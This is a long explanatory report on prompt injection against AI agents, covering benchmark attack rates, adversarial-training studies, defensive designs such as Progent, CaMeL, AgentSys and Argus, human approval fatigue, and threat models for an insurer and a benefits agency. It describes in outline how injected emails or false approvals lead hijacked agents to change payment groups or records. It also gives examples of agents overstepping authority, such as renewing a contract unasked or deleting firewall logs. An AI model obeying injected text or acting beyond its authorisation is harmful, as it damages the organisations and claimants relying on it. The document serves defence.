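PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to show that models are vulnerable, and it advertises the highest attack success rates of any benchmark on leading models. Anthropic has the opposite incentive. Opus 5 scored 0 per cent in one test and 10 per cent in another, but the tasks, attacks and software were all different, so the gap could arise without either company doing anything improper.

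The margins of error imply only about 200 results per model. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap widely, so the table doesn't establish which is safer. The wider spread is more informative. Attacks succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time on average across the 21 models PromptArmor originally tested, and 91.4 per cent of the time against xAI's Grok 4.5. An organisation that picks a model on price alone could choose one that is many times easier to hijack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, isn't in the ranking, and its predecessor's rate of 7.6 per cent may not apply to it.

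Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents, which is listed in the outline of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Comparing such a section's results with FrontierBreach requires knowing how many tries the attacker had and whether the safeguards were on, because those two conditions changed the injection success rate for Opus 4.6 by tens of percentage points.

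Some researchers now try to control such conditions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models through the same four AgentDojo environments using two attack routes, to test whether comparisons between models hold when the route changes. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time.

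The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, scored how many ways an attacker could reach each agent, how much damage the agent could do and what defences it had. It found that 11 per cent combined high exposure with strong defences. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported this figure under the headline claim that only 11 per cent of agents survive a single hostile document. The figure is not an injection success rate, since it doesn't mean that the other 89 agents received a hostile document and obeyed it. Tech Times calls the review independent but doesn't make clear who did the scoring, which matters when the subjects are commercial products.

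### Training on more attacks

Developers often harden a model by collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection may not give better protection.

The researchers used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each copy. That rate was 47.5 per cent for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5 per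 cent for the other.

He and colleagues think the tools kept finding the same trick. For instance, once a tool discovers that it can fool the agent by claiming the user's task is finished, it earns its reward by rewording that claim. Thousands of examples may then teach the model to resist only a few strategies. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, not in how the attack works.

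The result is weaker than it may sound. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that it comes down to 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection did worse in three of the four combinations, but in all except the first, the gap was only one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance.

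The study also compared two collections, so it doesn't show that training on attacks makes a model more vulnerable than no training. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the worse of the two trained copies resisted attacks on about half of the tasks.

One training method also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, could complete with no attacker present, from 40 to about 15 per cent. An attack success rate is hard to judge without this figure, because an agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious will have a low attack success rate but leave most of its work undone.

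In their own method, He and colleagues reward the attacking tool for finding new strategies. With this method, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than half a per cent of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. These are small models, and the problem may be less severe for the large ones that companies usually deploy. But when a vendor says it trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks, it is worth asking how many different strategies those attacks used.

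### What a low rate means for a deployer

A low success rate is useful because careless or opportunistic attackers will usually fail, and determined ones will need more tries, each of which gives the deployer a chance to notice. A large difference between two models on the same test is also a good reason to prefer the one with the lower rate.

If no injection succeeds in n independent tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit is 2.3 per cent for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios and 0.4 per cent for the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code's auto mode. At the latter rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 34 per cent chance of getting through. To show that a rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need about 3,000 tries without a success.

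Even 3,000 failed attacks would only cover the kinds of attack the tester thought of, which might not include a false report of a manager's approval. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, which used downloaded files, came within weeks of the 720 failed attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that experiments can't prove that a defence is robust, only fail to break it.

The deployer also has to account for the number of attempts. If the insurer receives 50 malicious tickets a month and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 45 per cent. The insurer doesn't know how many malicious tickets it will get, and the number could rise sharply once people learn that the desk uses an agent.

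CAISI warns against ignoring an attacker's goal just because attacks seldom achieve it, since stealing all of a user's files is far worse than sending a harmless email. *Ajar* gives a rough sense of the difference by weighting outcomes so that a 2 per cent chance of an unauthorised payment counts as much as a 54 per cent chance of a reversible change to the user's own draft. An average success rate across both would hide the more serious risk.

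A service desk also differs from the simulated offices and browsers in these tests. Its operator can run a more relevant test by copying the agent into a test environment with its real harness and permissions, giving skilled people several days to attack it, and counting the group changes and resets that go through. If the agent can still change the payments group, the insurer should give more weight to a single successful attack in that test than to a 2 per cent average.

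## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A deployer who can't be sure a model will resist every injection can still limit the damage when one succeeds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, recommends limits that hold even when an agent is mistaken or manipulated. It advises deployers to work out the "maximum completed effect", the most serious action an agent can complete before anything other than the agent has to approve it. For the service-desk agent, that might be adding an outsider to the payments group. A rule in the staff directory that rejects this change lowers the maximum, but a line in the system prompt forbidding it doesn't, because it works only if the model obeys.

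Limiting each tool separately may not be enough. In one of the guide's examples, an agent assigned to process invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The agent is allowed to pay that vendor, and the amount is within its limit, so every check on the payment passes. But nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

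Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker's text can get such an agent to fetch the data and send it out. Under this rule an agent may have any two of the three, so it may read both strangers' email and private files if it can't send anything out.

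Willison generally recommends removing the outgoing connection because this reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began reaching users in June 2026, limits outgoing requests. Willison welcomed it because fixed rules enforce the limit, rather than a model whose judgement an attacker could influence. Injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that users lose some functions in this mode and that it isn't meant for everyone.

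The lethal trifecta covers data theft but not write actions. If the insurer stopped its service-desk agent from sending anything outside the company, the agent would pass Willison's test, but a broker's email could still get it to change the payments group.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) extends Willison's rule to cover write actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (for example, by resetting a password or editing a record) or communicate externally. Meta gives an example of each permitted combination.

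| What the agent gives up | Meta's example | How the design enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | A coding agent that changes internal systems | It reads only content that has passed a filter based on who wrote it |
| Sensitive access | A research assistant that browses the web | Its browser runs in isolation, without the user's saved sessions |
| Free use of actions and messages | A travel assistant with the user's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment |

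Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The service-desk agent has all three, so under this rule it shouldn't clear the queue alone overnight. The insurer could restrict it to reading text written by staff, but staff often paste outsiders' emails into their tickets.

The rule is easy to apply during design, but it is coarse because it treats an agent with one write permission the same as an agent with 40. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

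### A written policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) turns least privilege into rules that an ordinary program can check. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values in the call. The program sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule allows.

1. Before the agent retrieves anything, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for the task.
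2. The agent proposes a tool call. The checking program either lets it through or returns an error that explains the refusal, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.
3. After a tool result arrives, the language model may propose a new policy, because the task may turn out to need other tools.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. A policy that allows nothing new takes effect at once. Any other policy needs approval.

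If allowed(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P permits, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

allowed(P′) ⊆ allowed(P)

The agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow between approvals. Injected text may fool the model that proposes the new policy, but it can't expand the agent's permissions unnoticed.

Suppose the insurer uses Progent for the employee's transfer from claims to reporting, and the ticket contains the broker's injected instruction. The policy written from the technician's request has two rules for write actions. One lets the agent remove this employee's account from the claims group, and the other lets it add that account to the reporting group.

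| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the employee from claims | Allowed | A rule names this account and this group |
| Add the employee to reporting | Allowed | A rule names this account and this group |
| Add the broker's account to payments | Refused | The rule for adding members names a different account and group |
| Reset a colleague's password | Refused | No rule covers password resets |

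The agent's service identity may still hold all 40 write permissions, but the agent can use only the two that the task needs. If the broker's email also fools the model that updates the policy, the solver classes the payments group as an expansion of the policy, and whoever approves expansions decides whether to allow it. The insurer can rule out that approval by adding a fixed policy that forbids all changes to the payments group, because fixed policies outrank the ones written for each task.

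With GPT-4o as the model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Even when the first policy never changed, the AgentDojo rate fell to 2.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only the permissions the task needs.

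The main objection to Progent is that someone has to write the policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Language models make mistakes too, especially when the request is vague. The solver can prove that a new policy is no broader than the old one, but it can't prove that the old one was correct.

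Progent also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and describes the task. When the agent clears the queue overnight, the request is only to handle the next ticket. A policy based on that request could safely allow little more than reading the ticket, and each write action would then require expanding the policy in response to the ticket's text. Somebody would have to approve these expansions overnight, or the insurer would have to write rules in advance for each kind of ticket. One rule might allow a password reset only if the new password goes to the phone number already on the employee's record. Writing a dozen such rules is feasible for a service desk, but a general assistant receives too many kinds of request for this approach.

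### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any outside text can influence it. The design builds on Willison's earlier idea of having one model plan and act while another handles untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains how the parts work together.

The planning model receives the user's request but not the content the agent retrieves. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A second model reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the plan needs, but it has no tools and can't send instructions to the planning model. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. A policy allows or denies each tool call based on the tool, the values and their tags.

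Suppose the technician asks the agent to move the employee named in a broker's email to the reporting group. The plan is to read the email, extract the name, find the account and add it to the group. An instruction in the email can't add a step, because the plan was complete before the agent read the email. It might still change the name that the second model extracts. But the tag shows that the name came from an outsider's email, so a policy can block the group change. When Tymshare's compiler tried to open a file, the operating system had no such record of whose authority the compiler was using.

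*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which connections and files a program can use. A sandbox that permits email also lets through messages containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can block individual messages based on where their contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, even in restricted form, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance what a plan will do. It recommends a smaller language built for security.

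The protection can make an agent much less useful. Wen and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5 per cent without a defence. It also used more than seven times as many tokens. A more capable model might write better plans and so lose less of its usefulness. But Kashyap and colleagues point out that adopting CaMeL also means replacing the software that runs the agent's tool calls.

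An agent can't plan some tasks until it has read the text that describes them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. An agent following a runbook has the same problem. The insurer could prepare a plan with a separate branch for each common kind of ticket, so that a ticket's text could determine which branch the agent follows but couldn't add a new one. Unusual tickets would go to a technician.

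### Keeping outside text out of the agent's memory

In an ordinary harness, injected text stays in the agent's input for the rest of the job, so it can influence every later decision. Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents on tasks with four tool calls and found that attacks succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when the injected text arrived with the first result, 15.4 per cent with the second and 5.9 per cent with the third.

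AgentSys keeps raw tool results away from the main agent. Before the main agent calls a tool, it must list the fields it needs, such as an employee's name and the group she is joining. A temporary worker agent reads the result and returns those fields, and an ordinary program rejects the reply if it isn't properly structured data. The worker may need to call other tools. If one of those calls could change something, a separate model first compares it with the user's request and the list of earlier calls. This model doesn't see the raw text, so an injection in that text can't address it directly. When the model rejects a call, the system removes passages that look like instructions and lets the worker try again, up to a fixed number of times.

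On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate from 30.7 to 0.8 per cent. It completed 64.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, perhaps because the main agent had less irrelevant text to process. It used about four times as many tokens. When Wen and colleagues used an automated tool to refine attacks against the design, the attack success rate rose to 2.1 per cent overall and 6.9 per cent in the simulated bank. The bank figure is more relevant to an insurer, whose agent can also access systems that control money.

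The agents are only partly separated, because a text field can still carry an attacker's words. The separation also offers little protection against false information, such as an invented approval, because even a worker agent that hasn't been hijacked will pass the claim on. A service desk that used AgentSys would still need to check approvals against a reliable record.

### Enforcement in the operating system

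Kashyap and colleagues put their defence, Argus, beneath the agent in the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must send the kernel a request known as a system call. An attacker can word an injected instruction in endless ways, but it can affect the computer only if some program makes a system call.

Argus records what the user typed and uses it to work out which files and websites the task involves. A request to summarise a report gives the agent permission to read that report but not to delete it. Text from web pages or tool results never adds permissions. If the agent, or any program it started, tries to send data to the network or change files outside its working folder, the kernel holds the operation until Argus has checked it. Argus uses simple comparisons to decide the clear cases and a separate language model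 to judge the rest.

If nothing authorises the operation, Argus stops only the program that attempted it. The command fails, and the agent can try another way to finish the task. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session. It also tracks programs that have read passwords or keys, and restricts where they can send data afterwards.

The researchers tested Argus on 126 attacks in which agents ran real commands. They tried each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once.

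| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% |

The share of tasks that agents completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Argus was best at stopping attacks that ran unfamiliar commands or stole credentials. It did worse against attacks that resembled ordinary reading and searching. Those attacks still succeeded between 53 and 80 per cent of the time on every model except Opus 4.7. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised false alarms in 28 per cent of runs that contained no attack.

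Argus suits agents that run commands on their own machine, as Cline's sorting agent did. Kashyap and colleagues note that it would still apply after an attack like the one on GitHub Copilot's settings, because it doesn't depend on the agent's own approval prompts. It would protect the service desk less, because group changes there are made in a directory that is probably on another machine. Argus evaluates a connection mainly by its destination, and the agent has to contact the directory all day. The check on the payments group therefore belongs in the directory, which follows OpenAI's advice to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

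An agent can also do harm through actions it is allowed to take. Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing false content into a file that the user asked the agent to edit. In Zhang and colleagues' refund dispute, a policy could require the amount to match the platform's order record, and CaMeL's tags could show whether the amount came from there. But someone would have to realise in advance that the source of the amount matters.

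### What the protection costs in usefulness

The results are hard to compare, because the teams used different models and tests.

| Design | Tested by | Test and model | Attack success, without and with the design | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Wen and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 7.2% | 63.5% → 63.4% |
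| CaMeL | Wen and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |
| AgentSys | Wen and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| CaMeL | Kashyap and colleagues | Real commands, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 45.2% | 98.4% → 77.0% |
| Argus | Kashyap and colleagues | Real commands, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 38.9% | 98.4% → 98.2% |

Each team found that its own design offered the best balance of security and usefulness. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers naturally choose tests that reflect the problem they set out to solve. Progent's attack success rate was seven times higher when another team tested it with a smaller model, so a deployer should treat a design's first published results as optimistic.

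The two tests of CaMeL measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Kashyap and colleagues gave the attacker five tries, and in 15 of their 126 scenarios the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. The other test's result of zero comes from one set of simulated offices and one style of attack.

If a service desk's agent completed 30 per cent of its tickets, technicians would have to handle the rest, and the desk might be tempted to switch the defence off. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push staff towards tools with less oversight. For an agent that releases payments, the insurer might still accept the lower completion rate.

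The designs act at different points, so a deployer can combine some of them with each other or with a more resistant model. Shi and colleagues ran Progent with a version of Meta SecAlign, the model trained against injection. The attack success rate was 4.8 per cent with the model alone and 0.3 per cent when Progent was added.

### Human approval

Meta's rule and several of these designs leave the hardest decisions to a person. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, a human reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, and no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions, so there was little to review. But the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone or accept a malicious address.

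Ordinary reviewers appear much less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers coded with an agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one of the agent's requests for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, an effect known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

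Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells auto mode as an alternative to manual approval. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, though they knew they were being evaluated. Still, the artificial setting alone can't easily explain a drop from 17 to 5 per cent, because the setting was the same throughout.

In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of its plans. The two figures don't measure the same kind of caution, because people may often reject a plan when they want the work done differently. Still, the figures suggest that people pay more attention when a decision is less frequent and covers something they care about.

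Approval also takes time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Many users were already avoiding the interruptions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

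This is a reason for the service desk agent to ask for approval rarely. If a technician has to approve every write action on 200 tickets a day, a harmful one will be easy to miss among dozens of routine resets. If the agent needs approval only for changes to groups that control money, the technician might see two or three requests a day and have time to call the manager named in the ticket.

The approval request should also show what the action will do. OpenAI recommends telling the approver the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A technician who sees only "Update directory group" has no reason to refuse. It would be better to tell the technician that an account created yesterday will be able to release payments, and that the request came from an outside email. The harness should assemble this message from the tool call and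 the directory's records, because a hijacked agent might describe its action misleadingly.

Willison agrees auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. OpenAI says a reviewing model should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Changes to who can release payments deserve the same review.

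### Logs and reversible actions

If an attack gets past every check, the damage depends partly on how quickly someone notices it and how much they can undo. Investigators can't identify an attack from the service account's name alone, so OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which agent did the work, what it did, what it acted on, who approved it and what changed. The log should also identify the text the agent read, or investigators can't tell a hijacked agent from one that made a mistake. Tickets often contain personal information, so it may be better to store a reference to the ticket than a copy.

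Refused calls belong in the log too, so that the insurer can trace repeated attempts to the tickets responsible.

Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate steps. A token the agent has passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and revoking a token doesn't necessarily halt work already under way. Cline, for example, removed its sorting agent promptly but missed a publishing token, which someone later used. OpenAI advises companies to practise both steps before they give an agent broad autonomy.

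A technician can remove an account from the payments group in seconds, but can't recall a payment it has already released. The insurer could make new members of the group wait until the next working day before releasing payments, and have their membership expire unless a manager renews it. It could also keep earlier versions of policyholder records. *Ajar* weights an irreversible change to someone else's property nine times as heavily as a reversible one, so these measures could considerably reduce the potential damage without removing any of the agent's permissions. The wait would also prevent new members of the payments team from releasing payments on their first day.

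Even a reversible change becomes harder to undo with time. If the agent altered a policyholder's record three weeks ago, staff may have made legitimate changes since. Restoring the old version would erase their work, so someone has to decide which edits to keep.

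## How the threats to companies and public bodies differ

Even if the insurer and the benefits agency bought the same service-desk agent and gave it the same 40 write permissions, they would face somewhat different attackers and consequences. A threat model describes what an organisation is protecting, from whom, through which channels an attack could come, and what the consequences would be. The two models below are for the hypothetical service desks, so their entries are judgements about typical organisations.

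| | Insurance company | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Claim payments, policyholder records, staff accounts, pricing models | Benefit payments, claimant records, staff accounts, correct legal decisions |
| Likely attackers and their aims | Fraudsters and extortionists after money; competitors and foreign states after data | Fraudsters and extortionists after money; foreign states after data or disruption |
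| Channels for outsiders' text | Brokers' emails, claims, repair invoices | Applications, appeals, evidence from doctors and employers, data from other agencies |
| Permissions and older systems | Resets, group changes and record edits, with old policy systems behind them | The same permissions, with old payment systems and links to other agencies behind them |
| Dependence on suppliers | Can buy any product, but relies on the vendor to fix it | Can often buy only approved products, and relies on the vendor to fix them |
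| Who is harmed by a wrongful change | Policyholders and the company | Claimants, some with no other income, and taxpayers |

Companies and public bodies face many similar threats. Old systems, for instance, can be a problem for both because they may offer only broad permissions, so an agent that needs to edit one record must have permission to edit them all. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, lists legacy technology among the reasons that organisations still grant such broad access. A century-old insurer may have more trouble with this than a new government agency.

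### Who can put text in front of the agent

A benefits agency has to accept applications from the public, including people who mean it harm, and it can't drop a claimant the way an insurer can drop a troublesome broker. But companies also deal with strangers. A driver whose car was hit by a policyholder can send the insurer a claim without being its customer, and Cline let anyone with a GitHub account start its sorting agent.

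The agency has to accept applications, but it doesn't have to show them to an agent with write access. A clerk or a separate read-only agent could take in each application and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the claimant's number and the type of request, so the service-desk agent would never see the claimant's own words. Anthropic advises running its code-reviewing tool only on changes from trusted people, but the agency can't restrict applications in the same way.

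An open channel also gives attackers more tries. At 50 malicious tickets a month, the insurer's chance of at least one successful attack in a year was about 45 per cent. If the agency used the same agent and received 200 such tickets a month, its chance would be about 91 per cent. The fourfold difference in ticket numbers is an assumption, since neither kind of organisation publishes how many malicious tickets it gets.

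Some of the text will come from other people's agents. NIST warns that organisations may struggle to tell a customer from an agent when the customer has given the agent their password. The insurer could require its customers to use an app that identifies agents. The agency could offer the same app, but it would have to keep the less secure channels open for claimants who can't use it.

### Foreign states, fraud and extortion

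Foreign governments attack public bodies, but the insurer in the example also has to include them in its threat model. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people, and American officials suspected China. The same year, the health insurer Anthem disclosed the theft of nearly 79 million people's records. Investigators working for US state insurance regulators concluded, with medium confidence, that Anthem's attacker was working for a foreign government.

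In both cases the intruders stole data. A spy may have little reason to change a claimant's address, but a foreign state with write access might create an administrator account for later use or corrupt enough records to stop payments. These aims are plausible, especially during a political crisis, but nobody has publicly tied a foreign state to the attacks on Cline or Amazon Q.

Fraud is a more obvious use of write access, and it threatens public bodies as well as companies. Benefits agencies pay large sums to people their staff have never met. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that unemployment insurance had lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud during the pandemic. Fraudsters could steal this money by filing false claims, often under stolen names. Hijacking an agent that edits claimant records could give them another way to steal benefits.

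Extortionists also attack both companies and public bodies. Ransomware disrupted the city governments of Atlanta in 2018 and Baltimore in 2019. A public body may find it politically harder to pay a ransom, but residents will still want their services restored.

Theft of trade secrets is a greater concern for companies than for public bodies. A competitor could profit from an insurer's pricing model, while a benefits agency usually publishes its rules. But stealing a pricing model requires only read access, so this difference matters little when an administrator decides which groups and records the agent may change.

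### What follows a wrongful change

A policyholder who no longer trusts her insurer can buy her next policy elsewhere, but someone claiming public benefits can't switch to another agency. This difference is smaller during an insurance claim. If the policyholder's house has burned down, no other insurer will cover the fire, so she depends on her insurer's records as much as a benefits claimant depends on the agency's.

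Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much incorrect records can harm people who cannot get support elsewhere. The government used averaged income figures to calculate welfare recipients' supposed debts. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme involved neither an attacker nor a language model. An injected instruction would probably affect far fewer people, but they would face a similar problem because the agency would treat its own record as correct until they proved otherwise.

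An agency's decisions also have legal force, and people have rights to challenge them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing, so the protection depends on the benefit.

Suppose an attacker gets a benefits agency's AI agent to raise the income in a claimant's record. The payment system calculates a lower benefit, and the agency sends her a formal notice with a deadline for appeal. She can appeal, but she may have to live on less money while she waits. If the attacker changes her bank details instead, there may be no notice and nothing to appeal, and she will find out when the payment doesn't arrive.

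Appeal rights can also make an attack harder to undo. If the agent wrongly raises an accomplice's benefit, a technician can restore the old figure in the database, but the agency may have to give notice and hold a hearing before it cuts the payment. An insurer has to respect its contracts and answer to its regulator, but it can usually correct an internal record without a hearing. The agency therefore benefits more from delaying the effect of an agent's edits. If a change waits a day before it reaches the payment system, the agency can cancel it much more easily than a decision it has already issued.

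The agency may also have to explain the decision to a judge or tribunal. It will need to know which document the agent relied on, and it will not be able to justify the decision just by saying that the system changed it.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

When a company and a public body use the same agent, the differences between the threats they face are arguably ones of degree. In both settings, the agent puts trusted and untrusted text into one input and can misuse whatever permissions it holds. A public body that buys a commercial product also gets its flaws. Attacks on suppliers have reached both sectors before. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and the White House later said that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

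A rough formula helps separate what the two organisations share from what they don't:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If the insurer and the agency run the same model and harness with the same permissions, an attacker's chance of success per attempt should be similar against both. The number of attempts and the harm can differ a great deal. On this view, the objection is right about how the attack works, and a defence that the insurer has tested will probably help the agency. But the formula treats all harm as one quantity, which doesn't fit well with a legal decision the agency can't simply withdraw, or with its duty to keep serving someone it suspects of sending malicious tickets.

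### GenAI.mil and government approval of cloud services

The clearest example of a public body using commercial models is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to MeriTalk. By then, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million staff had signed up. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported even heavier use in September.

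All 3 million of the department's staff can also build agents on the platform with a tool that requires no coding, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. The agents can take in data from various sources and carry out multi-step tasks, and their makers can share them with colleagues for immediate use. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored, reports that staff built more than 40,000 agents in the first week and have built over half a million since.

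Companies seem to connect agents faster than US states do, judging by the NASCIO and McKinsey surveys, but this may not be true of the Pentagon, since few companies can have half a million agents. It is unclear how many of the Pentagon's agents have write access. The department's own examples write after-action reports, turn images into memos and help build apps for analysing financial data. None of them resets passwords or moves accounts between groups.

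The platform's main stated limit is on the data it may handle. US federal agencies generally need a security approval before they can put their information in a cloud service. Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, a programme that lets many agencies reuse one assessment of a service. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. The Department of War certified all the tools on GenAI.mil at launch for Impact Level 5, which covers controlled unclassified information. Such information isn't secret, but laws or government policies restrict who may see it. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's approval took months of security testing.

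Some parts of the department set stricter limits. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Navy made GenAI.mil its standard service for controlled information in June 2026. According to Executive Gov, the Navy's memo bans protected health information and personally identifiable information from the platform, even though it is approved for controlled information. An agent like the one at the benefits agency couldn't do its job under that rule, because nearly every claimant record identifies a person. The memo also gave Navy organisations 15 days to report every generative AI capability they were using or planning, which suggests that headquarters did not have a complete list.

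A cloud approval mainly concerns how the supplier stores data, controls access to its servers and responds to faults. It doesn't measure how often an agent will follow injected text, and it can't cover the permissions of an agent that an employee builds afterwards. Gemini on GenAI.mil also checks its answers against Google Search, so text from the public web can reach a model approved for restricted information. The benefits agency should therefore treat an approval as a reason to trust the supplier's data centre, and test the agent separately.

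Limiting an agency to approved services may also leave it with fewer models to choose from and a longer wait for newer ones that resist injections better. The Pentagon waited about nine months between its first assistant and the next two, although the delay may have had other causes.

The military keeps classified systems on separate networks, which makes it much harder for a stranger to send an agent anything. The remaining routes include insiders, compromised suppliers and documents that staff bring in from less secure networks. A successful attack could do far more damage than a changed benefit payment, and the public is unlikely to hear about it.

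### The guidance from five countries

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote their guidance on AI agents for readers in government, critical infrastructure and industry. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance makes no separate recommendations for public bodies, which supports the view that companies and public bodies face the same underlying problem. It sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

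| Risk | The agencies' scenario | A similar fault at the service desk |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access, and an attacker uses it to approve payments | An agent that handles resets can also change the payments group |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up | A technician loses a role at noon, but the agent keeps using it all afternoon |
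| Behaviour | An insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them | A ticket asks for a reset and for the removal of earlier tickets |
| Structural | Agents pass vague tasks around until one picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions to the others | A categorising agent passes a ticket's text to an agent that can edit records |
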